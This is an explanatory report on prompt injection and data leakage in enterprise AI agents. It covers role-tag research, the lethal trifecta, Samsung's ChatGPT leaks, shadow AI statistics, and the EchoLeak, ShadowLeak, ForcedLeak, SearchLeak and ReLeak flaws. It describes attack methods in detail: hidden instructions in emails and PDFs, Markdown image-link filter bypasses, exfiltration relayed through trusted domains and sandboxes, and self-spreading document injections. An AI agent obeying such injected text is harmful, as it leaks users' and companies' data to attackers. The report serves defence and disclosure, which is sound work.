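# Prompt injection, tool misuse and data leakage in AI agents, and the enterprise demand for governance

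## How AI agents read text and use tools, and why both can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to carry out a task. A tool is a function the model can call to act outside the conversation, for example to send an email, query a database or delete a file. An ordinary chatbot takes in text and produces text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps track of earlier turns, plans a sequence of actions and changes things in its environment. Each addition makes the agent more useful but also gives attackers another target.

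Companies that adopted generative AI from 2023 onwards ran into three security failures, caused by outside attackers, by agents themselves and by employees. Attackers use prompt injection, writing text that makes a model follow their instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Their aim is often exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. Agents can delete the wrong files or clear a live database with no attacker involved. This is one form of tool misuse, which is any harmful or unauthorised use of a tool by an agent, whether or not an attacker caused it. Employees leak confidential material when they paste it into an AI product. The practice is called shadow AI if the employer has not approved the product or cannot see its use.

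The distinction matters because the remedies only partly overlap. The software engineer Simon Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* on his blog, treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about injection. A filter for hostile text does not stop an agent from misjudging which database is the test copy. Limiting what the agent may delete helps in both cases, but it does not stop an employee from sharing company data with a separate chatbot.

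Enterprise AI governance is a company's set of rules, records and technical controls covering which AI it uses, what that AI can access, and who is responsible for it. Failures of AI agents may have created the demand for governance, but new regulation and the growth of AI use could explain the same demand even if no incident had occurred. Choosing between these explanations requires some understanding of what goes wrong inside an agent.

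### From a request to an action

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer needs 10,000 steel brackets, and three suppliers have emailed their offers as PDF files. A buyer asks an AI purchasing agent to compare the offers and recommend one. The agent has four tools, which let it read the purchasing mailbox, look up company records such as past prices and the budget ceiling, send email, and place orders.

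1. Software assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions (use approved suppliers, say), adds a description of each tool, and then adds the buyer's request.
2. The model produces text. At this point the text is a structured request, with the name of the mailbox tool and the messages to open.
3. Ordinary software carries out that request. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, and OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise places the execution of code on the application's side. The software acts with someone's permissions, in many products the user's own.
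4. The software appends the text of the three offers to everything the model has received so far.
5. The model processes the longer text and produces either another tool request or a final answer. If it is a request, the loop goes back to step 3.

This process has two weak points. In step 3, software acts on whatever the model outputs, with the authority of a person who may not be watching. In step 4, text written by strangers enters the same input as the company's instructions.

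### One stream of text

The model receives a single string of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, although the buyer sees a conversation with separate speakers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers try to give this string some structure. The provider's software inserts role tags, which label stretches of it as the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own earlier reasoning or the output of a tool. Users of a commercial service cannot add real tags, because the software neutralises any lookalike they type. The tag for tool output should mark the text that follows as information with no authority to give the model orders.

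These tags began as speaker labels that people typed by hand in 2020, because GPT-3 would otherwise continue a question with more questions. The labels became tags with ChatGPT in 2022, and developers later added more for tool output and reasoning as they needed them. Systems that send email and spend money now rely on this formatting as their security boundary.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the boundary holds inside the model by using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on snippets of neutral web text, each wrapped in every tag in turn. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe rated the model's reasoning as reasoning with a probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with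 every tag removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. Writing style had the same internal effect as the tag, and outweighed it when the two conflicted.

In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a file of secrets, success rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source of the command to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but in a related attack the team also reworded the hostile texts to remove the imitated style while keeping the meaning, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. The experiments used models from 2025. The leading commercial models of 2026 mostly resist the related attack, but according to Ye and colleagues they seem to do so by rejecting reasoning in an unfamiliar style, so they would still be judging text by its style rather than its tag.

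### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. An attacker types SQL into, say, the name field of a web form, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own command, so the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with a placeholder and supply the value separately. The database never interprets that value as a command, so if someone types a deletion command into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

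Prompt injection is named for its resemblance to SQL injection, although several people noticed the problem independently. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) names Jon Cefalu as the person who reported it, and Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* says the company's patent application called the flaw "command injection". On 13 May, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva used the words "prompt injection" when asking whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to an equivalent of SQL injection.

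Neither event drew much notice, but the problem did on 11 September, when Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a sentence, followed instructions in the sentence instead. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", which is still used, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison (2025) has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term four months earlier.

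In his original post, Willison also hoped that model providers would offer the equivalent of a parameterised query, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A database handles commands and stored values differently, so an engineer can keep them separate. A language model simply predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, the model processes it together with the recruiter's instruction, and no later step separates the two. Developers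 can train a model to give priority to the real instructions, or mark the outside text as data. Both measures help, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

David C concludes from this that there is a good chance engineers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. A future model might still learn to track the source of text reliably, and the measurements of role tags don't rule that out. The evidence is much stronger for the narrower claim that current models have no reliable boundary between instructions and data.

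Goodside's examples were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing. Some companies were unconcerned, since a user who tricks a chatbot into saying something silly mostly embarrasses the vendor. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls that kind of trick jailbreaking and complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them.

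Indirect prompt injection is much harder to dismiss, because the attacker places the text in content that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They showed that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser when it read the page. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, and warned that such attacks could lead to data theft, fraud, false summaries, and worms that spread as email assistants read and send messages. A user can become a victim just by asking for a summary. By 2026 OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, had linked prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk (Help Net Security, *Prompt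 injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, 2026).

### The confused deputy

If supplier C wants to know what its two rivals have bid, it can't access the manufacturer's mailbox, but the purchasing agent can. So supplier C hides a paragraph in its PDF, in white text on a white background, that tells the agent to include the rival prices and the budget ceiling in a routine reply. The model requests the records and then requests to send the reply. The software allows both requests because they are within the agent's permissions, so supplier C doesn't need to steal a password or break an access rule.

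Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. A programmer can fix this fault in conventional software, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably identify whose words led to a request. He therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

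David C takes a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Once the purchasing agent has opened supplier C's offer, it may do only what supplier C could do, which is little more than submit an offer. The rule is sound, but an agent that follows it cannot consult the budget after reading the bids, and the developer has to split the job so that the part that reads offers never has access to the important tools.

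### Taking the lethal trifecta apart

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, text written by an attacker can cause it to find valuable data and send it out. Meta's later Rule of Two builds on the same idea and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties. The purchasing agent has all three, so it is worth removing them one at a time.

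Suppose the agent handles each offer in a separate run and has no access to the records or the rest of the mailbox. The hidden paragraph then can't make it leak private data from them. It can still corrupt the agent's account of supplier C's own offer, by making the agent leave out a penalty clause or describe an untested part as certified. Greshake and colleagues had already listed false summaries of this sort. If the agent still has the email tool, the paragraph can also make it send the buyer's colleagues a link to a fraudulent login page. Microsoft points out in a July 2025 account of its defences that such a message passes the usual checks for forged senders because it comes from the user's own account.

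**No untrusted content.** Suppliers might instead fill in a form that accepts only a price, a delivery date and a part number from a fixed list, with ordinary code rejecting everything else. A supplier could still lie about the price but couldn't insert an instruction. However, every other source the agent reads needs the same treatment. The company's records may contain a note that someone copied from an old email. Chu describes two other routes, which are an agent's long-term memory, which a document can corrupt weeks before any harm appears, and the descriptions of tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. If the company closes all these routes, no injected instruction can reach the agent. But an agent that cannot read offers as suppliers write them loses most of its advantage over a spreadsheet.

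**No external communication.** Removing the email tool is not enough, because data can leave in other ways. Microsoft lists less obvious routes, including an image whose web address contains the stolen data. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker. A purchase order with a comments field can also carry data out. Willison still considers external communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making a product much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, restricts it by limiting outbound network requests, but OpenAI warns that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer. In the example, the budget ceiling stays inside the company, but the agent may still rank supplier C first and give a well-written justification.

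The trifecta is therefore a test for data theft but not for sabotage or bias, and a rigged recommendation could easily cost a purchasing department more than a leaked price.

### Controls that lower the odds and controls that block

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic controls make attacks less likely to succeed but can miss some. One example is Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques. Deterministic controls use ordinary code to block a defined action whatever the model outputs. For example, when the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that data could leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route instead of trying to recognise every text that might exploit it.

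Willison is scornful of products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at the fourteenth attempt. A dishonest supplier could easily send fourteen PDFs. Real attempts are not independent, however, because a filter may stop every variant of one idea and an attacker may learn from each failure.

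Deterministic controls can fail for a different reason: they cover only the actions their author thought to define. Anthropic's Claude could open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it or it appeared on a page Claude had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this rule, even though the code enforced it as written. Paul used a site of nested links to lead Claude to spell out a user's name one letter at a time through the links it chose. Anthropic then removed Claude's permission to follow links from opened pages.

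Asking a human to approve risky actions combines the two types. Code can guarantee that the agent stops and waits, but not that the person will refuse a dangerous action, and the chance of refusal may be low. In an Anthropic study published in August 2026 and reported by Willison, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and at one point the experimenters replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier would have blocked 89% of these commands. The figures come from the company that sells the classifier, and paid testers have less to lose than employees working on their own systems, but the gap is wide enough to make human approval a weak guarantee.

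The remaining defence is least privilege, the long-standing rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The purchasing agent could be allowed to read the three offers but no other mail, and to place orders only with approved suppliers and below a fixed sum, while ordinary code compares the prices. These restrictions do not depend on recognising an attack, so they limit the damage whether the agent follows a hidden paragraph in a PDF or misreads 10,000 brackets as 100,000.

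In practice, governance requires someone to set those limits, know that the agent exists, log its tool calls and answer for the result. But if the buyer gets impatient and copies all three offers into a private chatbot account, the company's software has no tool call to block.

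## Employees who put company secrets into a chatbot at Samsung

Samsung Electronics allowed staff in its semiconductor division to use ChatGPT from 11 March 2023, and within twenty days it had found three cases of employees entering confidential material. No attacker was involved; the employees wanted help with their work, and the chatbot did what they asked. Company executives had attended an online seminar on ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. The division had opened access with only a notice telling staff to be careful with internal information, while Samsung's phone and appliance division still prohibited ChatGPT.

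*Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023) first reported the leaks in the Korean magazine The Economist on 30 March. One employee got an error from a program that downloads data from a database of facility measurements, so he pasted all of its source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text with an app from the internet company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to turn the text into minutes. Samsung did not count the use of Naver's app as a separate leak, although Naver is also an outside company.

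Later accounts differ on the number of leaks and their date. The memo announcing Samsung's ban dated a leak of source code to April, according to The Japan Times (2023). Some newspapers mention only one employee. The April leak could be a fourth case, but the memo may have the month wrong, and nobody has described a separate incident. Three is the best-supported count, although most English-language reports that give it, such as CIO Dive's, rely on Jeong's article without independent confirmation. Jeong does not date the cases, so their order is unknown. Samsung declined to confirm them to Jeong but acknowledged in its memo that engineers had uploaded source code.

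### From a size limit to a ban

Samsung first limited each question to 1,024 bytes, which is about a thousand characters of program code or 340 Korean characters in the usual encoding. The cap would have stopped anyone from pasting in a whole program at once, but an employee could still enter a confidential production figure in one line or send a long file in pieces. Samsung also warned that it might block ChatGPT on the company network if a similar accident happened again, and it considered building its own AI service.

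*Samsung bans employees from using AI after spotting ChatGPT data leak* (Gurman, 2023), published by Bloomberg, reported that the ban came in a memo on 1 May. It covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones, and internal networks. IBTimes UK's *Samsung bans use of AI tools like ChatGPT over security concerns* describes the ban as temporary, until Samsung could offer a secure way to use such tools. Employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs, according to Fortune (2023). However, company officials quoted in KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* said that the chip business, where the leaks had happened, had sharply curtailed the use of these tools without prohibiting it entirely.

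### What "leak" means here

When an employee types a secret into a chatbot, it reaches the provider's servers. The provider may keep it and may train a later model on it, and another customer may eventually see it. Press coverage of Samsung often treated the fact that secrets had reached the provider as proof that the rest had happened too.

Good evidence indicates that the material reached OpenAI. OpenAI probably kept it, since ChatGPT saved conversations by default, and Samsung told staff it could not retrieve text once an external server had stored it. But nobody has published a record of what OpenAI kept in these three cases, or for how long.

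The evidence that OpenAI trained its models on these texts is weaker. Jeong wrote that the code had become training data, and OpenAI's consumer terms at the time allowed it to train on conversations, but that permission does not show that OpenAI used these texts. Even if it did, its models would not necessarily be able to reproduce them.

No report identifies another customer who saw Samsung's material. The memo raised this only as a possibility, whereas TechRadar's *Samsung workers made a major error by using ChatGPT* said the notes and code were "now in the wild". Samsung's worry was still reasonable, because a chipmaker that has lost control of its code cannot prove that nobody else has read it. Material can also be exposed without a model being trained on it. On 20 March 2023, nine days after the chip division opened access, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's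 conversations.

### How the worry became a contract term

Some large employers had become cautious before Samsung's leaks. In January 2023, Amazon reminded its engineers not to give ChatGPT confidential information, according to *Samsung Bans Generative AI Tools Like ChatGPT After Employees Confide In Bot* (Leow, 2023). JPMorgan Chase restricted the chatbot in February, reportedly because of compliance concerns about outside software rather than a particular incident. Apple restricted it in May for fear of leaks.

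OpenAI had also begun to change its terms at least ten days before the leaks at Samsung started. From 1 March 2023, it stopped training on data that customers sent through its API, the interface that connects a company's own software to a model, unless the customer opted in. The default retention period was 30 days. But the API terms did not cover employees who used ChatGPT in a browser, as Samsung's staff did.

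ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched on 28 August 2023, closed that gap. OpenAI promised not to train on customers' business data or conversations, and to encrypt the conversations in transit and in storage. Customers could control how long OpenAI kept their data. An administrator console let them manage accounts and view usage statistics, and it supported single sign-on, which lets employees log in through their company's own system.

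These promises address most of the complaints in Samsung's memo, and they are the first clear case of corporate buyers' worries about AI shaping a product's terms. Secrets can still reach OpenAI, and customers have to trust it to honor its contractual promise not to train on their data, because they have no technical barrier of their own that would prevent such training.

A no-training promise was not enough for Samsung. The company relied mainly on its in-house model, Gauss, and announced the general adoption of outside AI services only in June 2026, almost three years after a product with such a promise became available. The Dong-Ilbo's *Samsung launches groupwide AI transformation* (2026) attributes the change to Gauss's lack of support among employees and to Samsung's conclusion that it needed the leading external models to stay competitive. Competition seems to have determined when Samsung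 adopted outside services, but security concerns still shaped the terms, since Samsung wanted separate security protections in its agreements with suppliers.

### How common shadow AI is now

The most widely repeated figure for shadow AI, the use of AI tools that an employer has not approved, also counts approved tools. It comes from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR, 2026), which draws on almost a hundred contributors and covers October 2024 to November 2025. The report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, meaning at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presented the 45% as the use of shadow AI.

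The type of account is a better measure in the same report. Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services on company devices through non-company accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. This fall is misleading because the number of users grew so much. If both percentages apply to regular users, the share of all employees who regularly used AI through such accounts rose from about 11% (72% of 15%) to about 30% (67% of 45%).

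Verizon sells security services, and at least one contributor to its DBIR has a more direct interest in the result. Keep Aware, which sells browser security, supplied data to the report. CyberSensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* (2026) treats Keep Aware's measurements as separate evidence that agrees with the DBIR, but it gives the same 67% and 45% as Keep Aware's own figures. Readers may therefore be looking at one dataset twice.

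Other network data show a similar pattern. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses records from LayerX, a browser-security firm that Akamai bought, found that 47% of companies' AI conversations took place outside corporate oversight. This doesn't contradict Verizon's 67%, which is a share of people rather than conversations. Akamai sells software that controls how employees use AI.

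Network records often cannot show whether an employer approved a tool, but surveys can ask employees directly. In November 2025, the research firm Sapio surveyed 2,000 British and American employees of organisations with more than 500 staff, and 49% said they used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned. BlackFog, which commissioned the survey, sells products that block data theft. *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* notes that the answers also depend on how clearly employers had explained their rules. This web page once repeated the mistaken reading of Verizon's 45%, but now cites the Sapio survey instead. The 49% figure covers everything from transcribing a public webinar to pasting customer records into a chatbot.

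None of these percentages measures actual harm. The closest to such a measure is IBM's annual study with the Ponemon Institute, which covered 602 organisations, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier, and that over two-thirds of the organisations had no governance process to limit it. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so the study cannot show how often shadow AI leads to a breach in companies generally. Nor does shadow AI's involvement in an incident mean that it was the cause. IBM sells both security and AI governance software.

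The vendors have an interest in high numbers, which is a reason to distrust any single percentage. But the practice is probably widespread, since the network records and the survey all show a great deal of it despite their different methods.

### Bans, filters and approved products

A company can easily enforce a ban on its own devices, because ordinary network software can block a website regardless of what the employee wants to send. Employers later used the same approach against AI browsers. But employees can still use their own phones. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, some Samsung workers who could not open AI tools on company computers reportedly moved work material to personal smartphones, used outside AI services there and transferred the results back. This is worse for the company than using the tools on company computers, because the files are now also on a private device and the security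 team has no record of the chat.

This account comes from one newspaper, which gave no estimate of how many people did it. Copying files to a phone takes more effort than pasting text into a browser, so the ban may still have reduced the amount of confidential material leaving Samsung. The web page on the 49% survey says that blocking without an alternative usually moves the activity elsewhere, but it cites no comparison of companies with and without bans. The evidence shows that a ban can push some use out of sight, but not that bans fail overall.

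Data loss prevention (DLP) software is a narrower approach that inspects what leaves the company. It typically checks outgoing text or files for patterns such as card numbers, confidentiality labels or fingerprints of known documents, then records the transfer, warns the employee or blocks it. Blocking is deterministic once the software finds a match, but it can only estimate whether reworded text contains a secret. Or Eshed, a vice president at Akamai, argues that traditional DLP was built for file transfers and emails and cannot keep up with prompts and personal accounts. That is partly a sales argument, and DLP products clearly catch some prompts. Verizon's data include 858,440 DLP events involving generative AI tools, with source code by far the most common material and research or technical documents in 3.2% of them.

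Those are the transfers that the software noticed, and the number it missed is unknown. At Samsung, a DLP filter with fingerprints of the company's code might well have caught the two employees who pasted in whole programs. The meeting transcript would have been harder to catch, because the meeting was recorded and transcribed on a smartphone, which produced new text that matched no stored document. Internal data can also leave through browser extensions, without anyone pasting it. In the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions, many of which collect the content of the pages a user visits.

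Employees have less reason to hide their chatbot use when their company provides an approved product. Samsung's phone and appliance division tested outside services with 2,500 employees before it opened ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to its staff in June 2026, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. The Korea Herald's *Korea Inc. races to put AI agent on every desk* (2026) reported that the chip division was by then using Claude and preparing to adopt ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) lists data protection, access management and security controls among the features of the version Samsung bought.

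Approving a chatbot changes the terms on which secrets leave a company more than it changes how many leave. CyberSensus reports that, in Keep Aware's data, only 23% of sensitive uploads to AI services went through personal or unverified accounts. The rest presumably went through employer-provided accounts, where the company has a contract and can keep a log. That is an improvement on private accounts, but the contract deals only with what employees send out. Once an approved assistant can also read the company's email, outsiders can feed it text by sending a message.

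## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one employee an email. Researchers at the AI security company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in May. Microsoft had placed several safeguards between an incoming email and a leak, and the attack got past all of them.

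### How an outside email reached the model

A language model doesn't learn a company's private business in training, so Copilot searches the company's data before it answers, a step called retrieval. It could search the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). In a common design, software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the user's question, and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question.

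Although only employees can ask Copilot questions, anyone can send them an email that it may retrieve. Copilot picks passages by relevance, so a stranger's email about parental leave can rank as highly as the personnel department's policy. If Copilot selects the email, the text enters the same input as the company's confidential files.

An email about one topic would match only a few questions, so Aim's researchers wrote a long one that repeated their instructions under headings on many everyday office subjects. They did not know how Microsoft's retrieval engine worked, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

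Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. It worked only once the victim asked Copilot a question that brought the email into the model's input. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the victim occasionally asks Copilot something at work, a reasonable assumption for a company that pays for it. The attacker could then take whatever was in the model's input, including the conversation so far and any files Copilot had retrieved.

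### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft's injection classifier should have stopped the email before the model received it. According to Reddy and Gujral, it would have flagged a message that openly gave orders to Copilot. But Aim's email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of good, real injections to train such classifiers on. More examples would help, but business email is full of instructions to the reader, so a filter strict enough to catch this message might also block a lot of legitimate mail.

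Copilot could not email the stolen data out on its own, but the injected instructions could make it write a link to the attacker's server with the data inside the web address. Microsoft had anticipated this, and its software removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. However, Markdown, the notation that chatbots use to format text, allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them, so a link in one of those forms reached the user's screen. If this had been the only gap, the attacker would have needed the victim to click the link.

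Putting the stolen data in an image's address removed the need for a click, because browsers load images automatically. The link filter was also supposed to remove external images, but it had the same gap for images as for links.

The browser would still have blocked the request. Microsoft had set a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a page may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. The list did include several of Microsoft's own domains, and one of these, which belonged to Teams, had a service that would fetch content from any web address it received. The researchers routed the image request through this service, with the attacker's address and the stolen data inside it, and Teams passed the data on. They had earlier found a similar service in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation.

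The browser enforced the policy as Microsoft had written it, but Microsoft had wrongly assumed that a trusted domain would not forward data to an untrusted one. Teams had also become a confused deputy, using its trusted position on an attacker's behalf.

Copilot also normally cites its sources, which could have led an employee or investigator back to the email. The injected text included an instruction not to cite it. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

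Most of these gaps were conventional web security bugs, which engineers know how to repair. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. So even after engineers close one route for leaking data, an attacker can send another email and look for a different route.

### Disclosure and severity

Microsoft had begun repairs by April 2025 and completed the fix in May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim released the details. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Aim had waited until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw.

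Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 ("critical") on the ten-point Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 ("high"). The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) contains both calculations. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attack worked over a network, was simple to carry out, required no account or user action, and seriously compromised confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, but the NVD accepted neither point. Under the CVSS formula, the wider damage alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the ability to alter data raises it further to 9.3.

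These base scores measure how bad an attack could be, not whether one has happened. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in commercial use. Here the word means that researchers had built an attack that worked against the real product. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, and they also report that Microsoft found no evidence of use by criminals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded the exploitation status as "none" on 14 June 2025.

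Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but doesn't explain how Microsoft established this. Microsoft was in a good position to check, since the stolen data would have passed through its servers. Customers had much less evidence, because the attack hid its source and looked like an ordinary question to Copilot.

The claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind needs qualification too. Willison, in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Ravia makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was new in combining theft without a click, a widely used business product and few limits on what an attacker could take. He says earlier demonstrations needed the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source, or could steal only restricted kinds of data.

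### The same pattern in other products

Researchers soon found similar flaws in other companies' products. In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's network could not detect the transfer.

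Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, in the same month. An attacker could put instructions in a public sales enquiry form, and Agentforce would follow them when an employee asked about the enquiry. Salesforce's list of trusted domains included one whose registration had expired, so the researchers bought it for about five dollars and received the leaked data there.

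In December 2025, Noma described GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise. If an employee's routine search retrieved a shared document, calendar invitation or email containing hidden instructions, those instructions could make Gemini send company data out through an image request.

The vendors fixed all of these flaws, but variants followed. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, a variant of ShadowLeak that sent data out one character at a time. The attacker supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, so ChatGPT could spell out a secret by opening the matching addresses in order.

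Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when it fixes a reported flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class of flaws. Its record with Copilot over the following eighteen months was mixed. In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack that hid instructions in a link to Microsoft's own site. It worked on the consumer version of Copilot, but business customers were not vulnerable. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed the same method working against Copilot's enterprise search, which surprised the researchers.

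SearchLeak required one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's software made such images harmless only after Copilot had finished its answer, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. The trusted list failed in much the same way as in EchoLeak, because it included Bing, whose image search would fetch an address supplied by the attacker.

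Microsoft patched SearchLeak and rated it critical but gave it a numerical score of only 6.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The NVD gave it 7.5. Microsoft's score was higher than the NVD's for EchoLeak but lower for SearchLeak, so a buyer would be unwise to rank flaws by either score alone.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, disclosed three more zero-click ways to steal data through Copilot, the closest successors to EchoLeak. The work came from the same research team, which had joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious emails, and Microsoft's injection protections failed to stop them, as in EchoLeak.

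Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the three ways the data got out. One again used an image and Bing. In another, Copilot created an Office or PDF file with the stolen data embedded in a web address, which Microsoft's background software then visited. The last used Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment where it runs programs. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the researchers got data out of this environment even though, according to Microsoft's documentation, it blocked outgoing network traffic.

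Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. ReLeak was research, and Cato knew of no affected customers, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes it as a "campaign" to steal data from victims. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The company sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but there is some evidence for it. Bing had already served as the relay in SearchLeak, and Cato reported the new image route weeks after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak.

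An attacker can also do harm without getting any data out. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports a flaw that Håkon Måløy disclosed in July, 144 days after reporting it to Microsoft. Hidden text in one document made Copilot halve every financial figure in a new report and copy the hidden text into that report. When an employee later used the report as a source, Copilot halved the figures in the next one. The attack spread only when someone asked Copilot to draft or edit a document, but by then the infected file was an ordinary internal report.

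Microsoft blocked Måløy's original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy got the full attack working with altered wording on GPT-5.6 a day after that upgrade, and this type of attack still worked when he published. He reported no use by criminals.

### What Microsoft gave its customers

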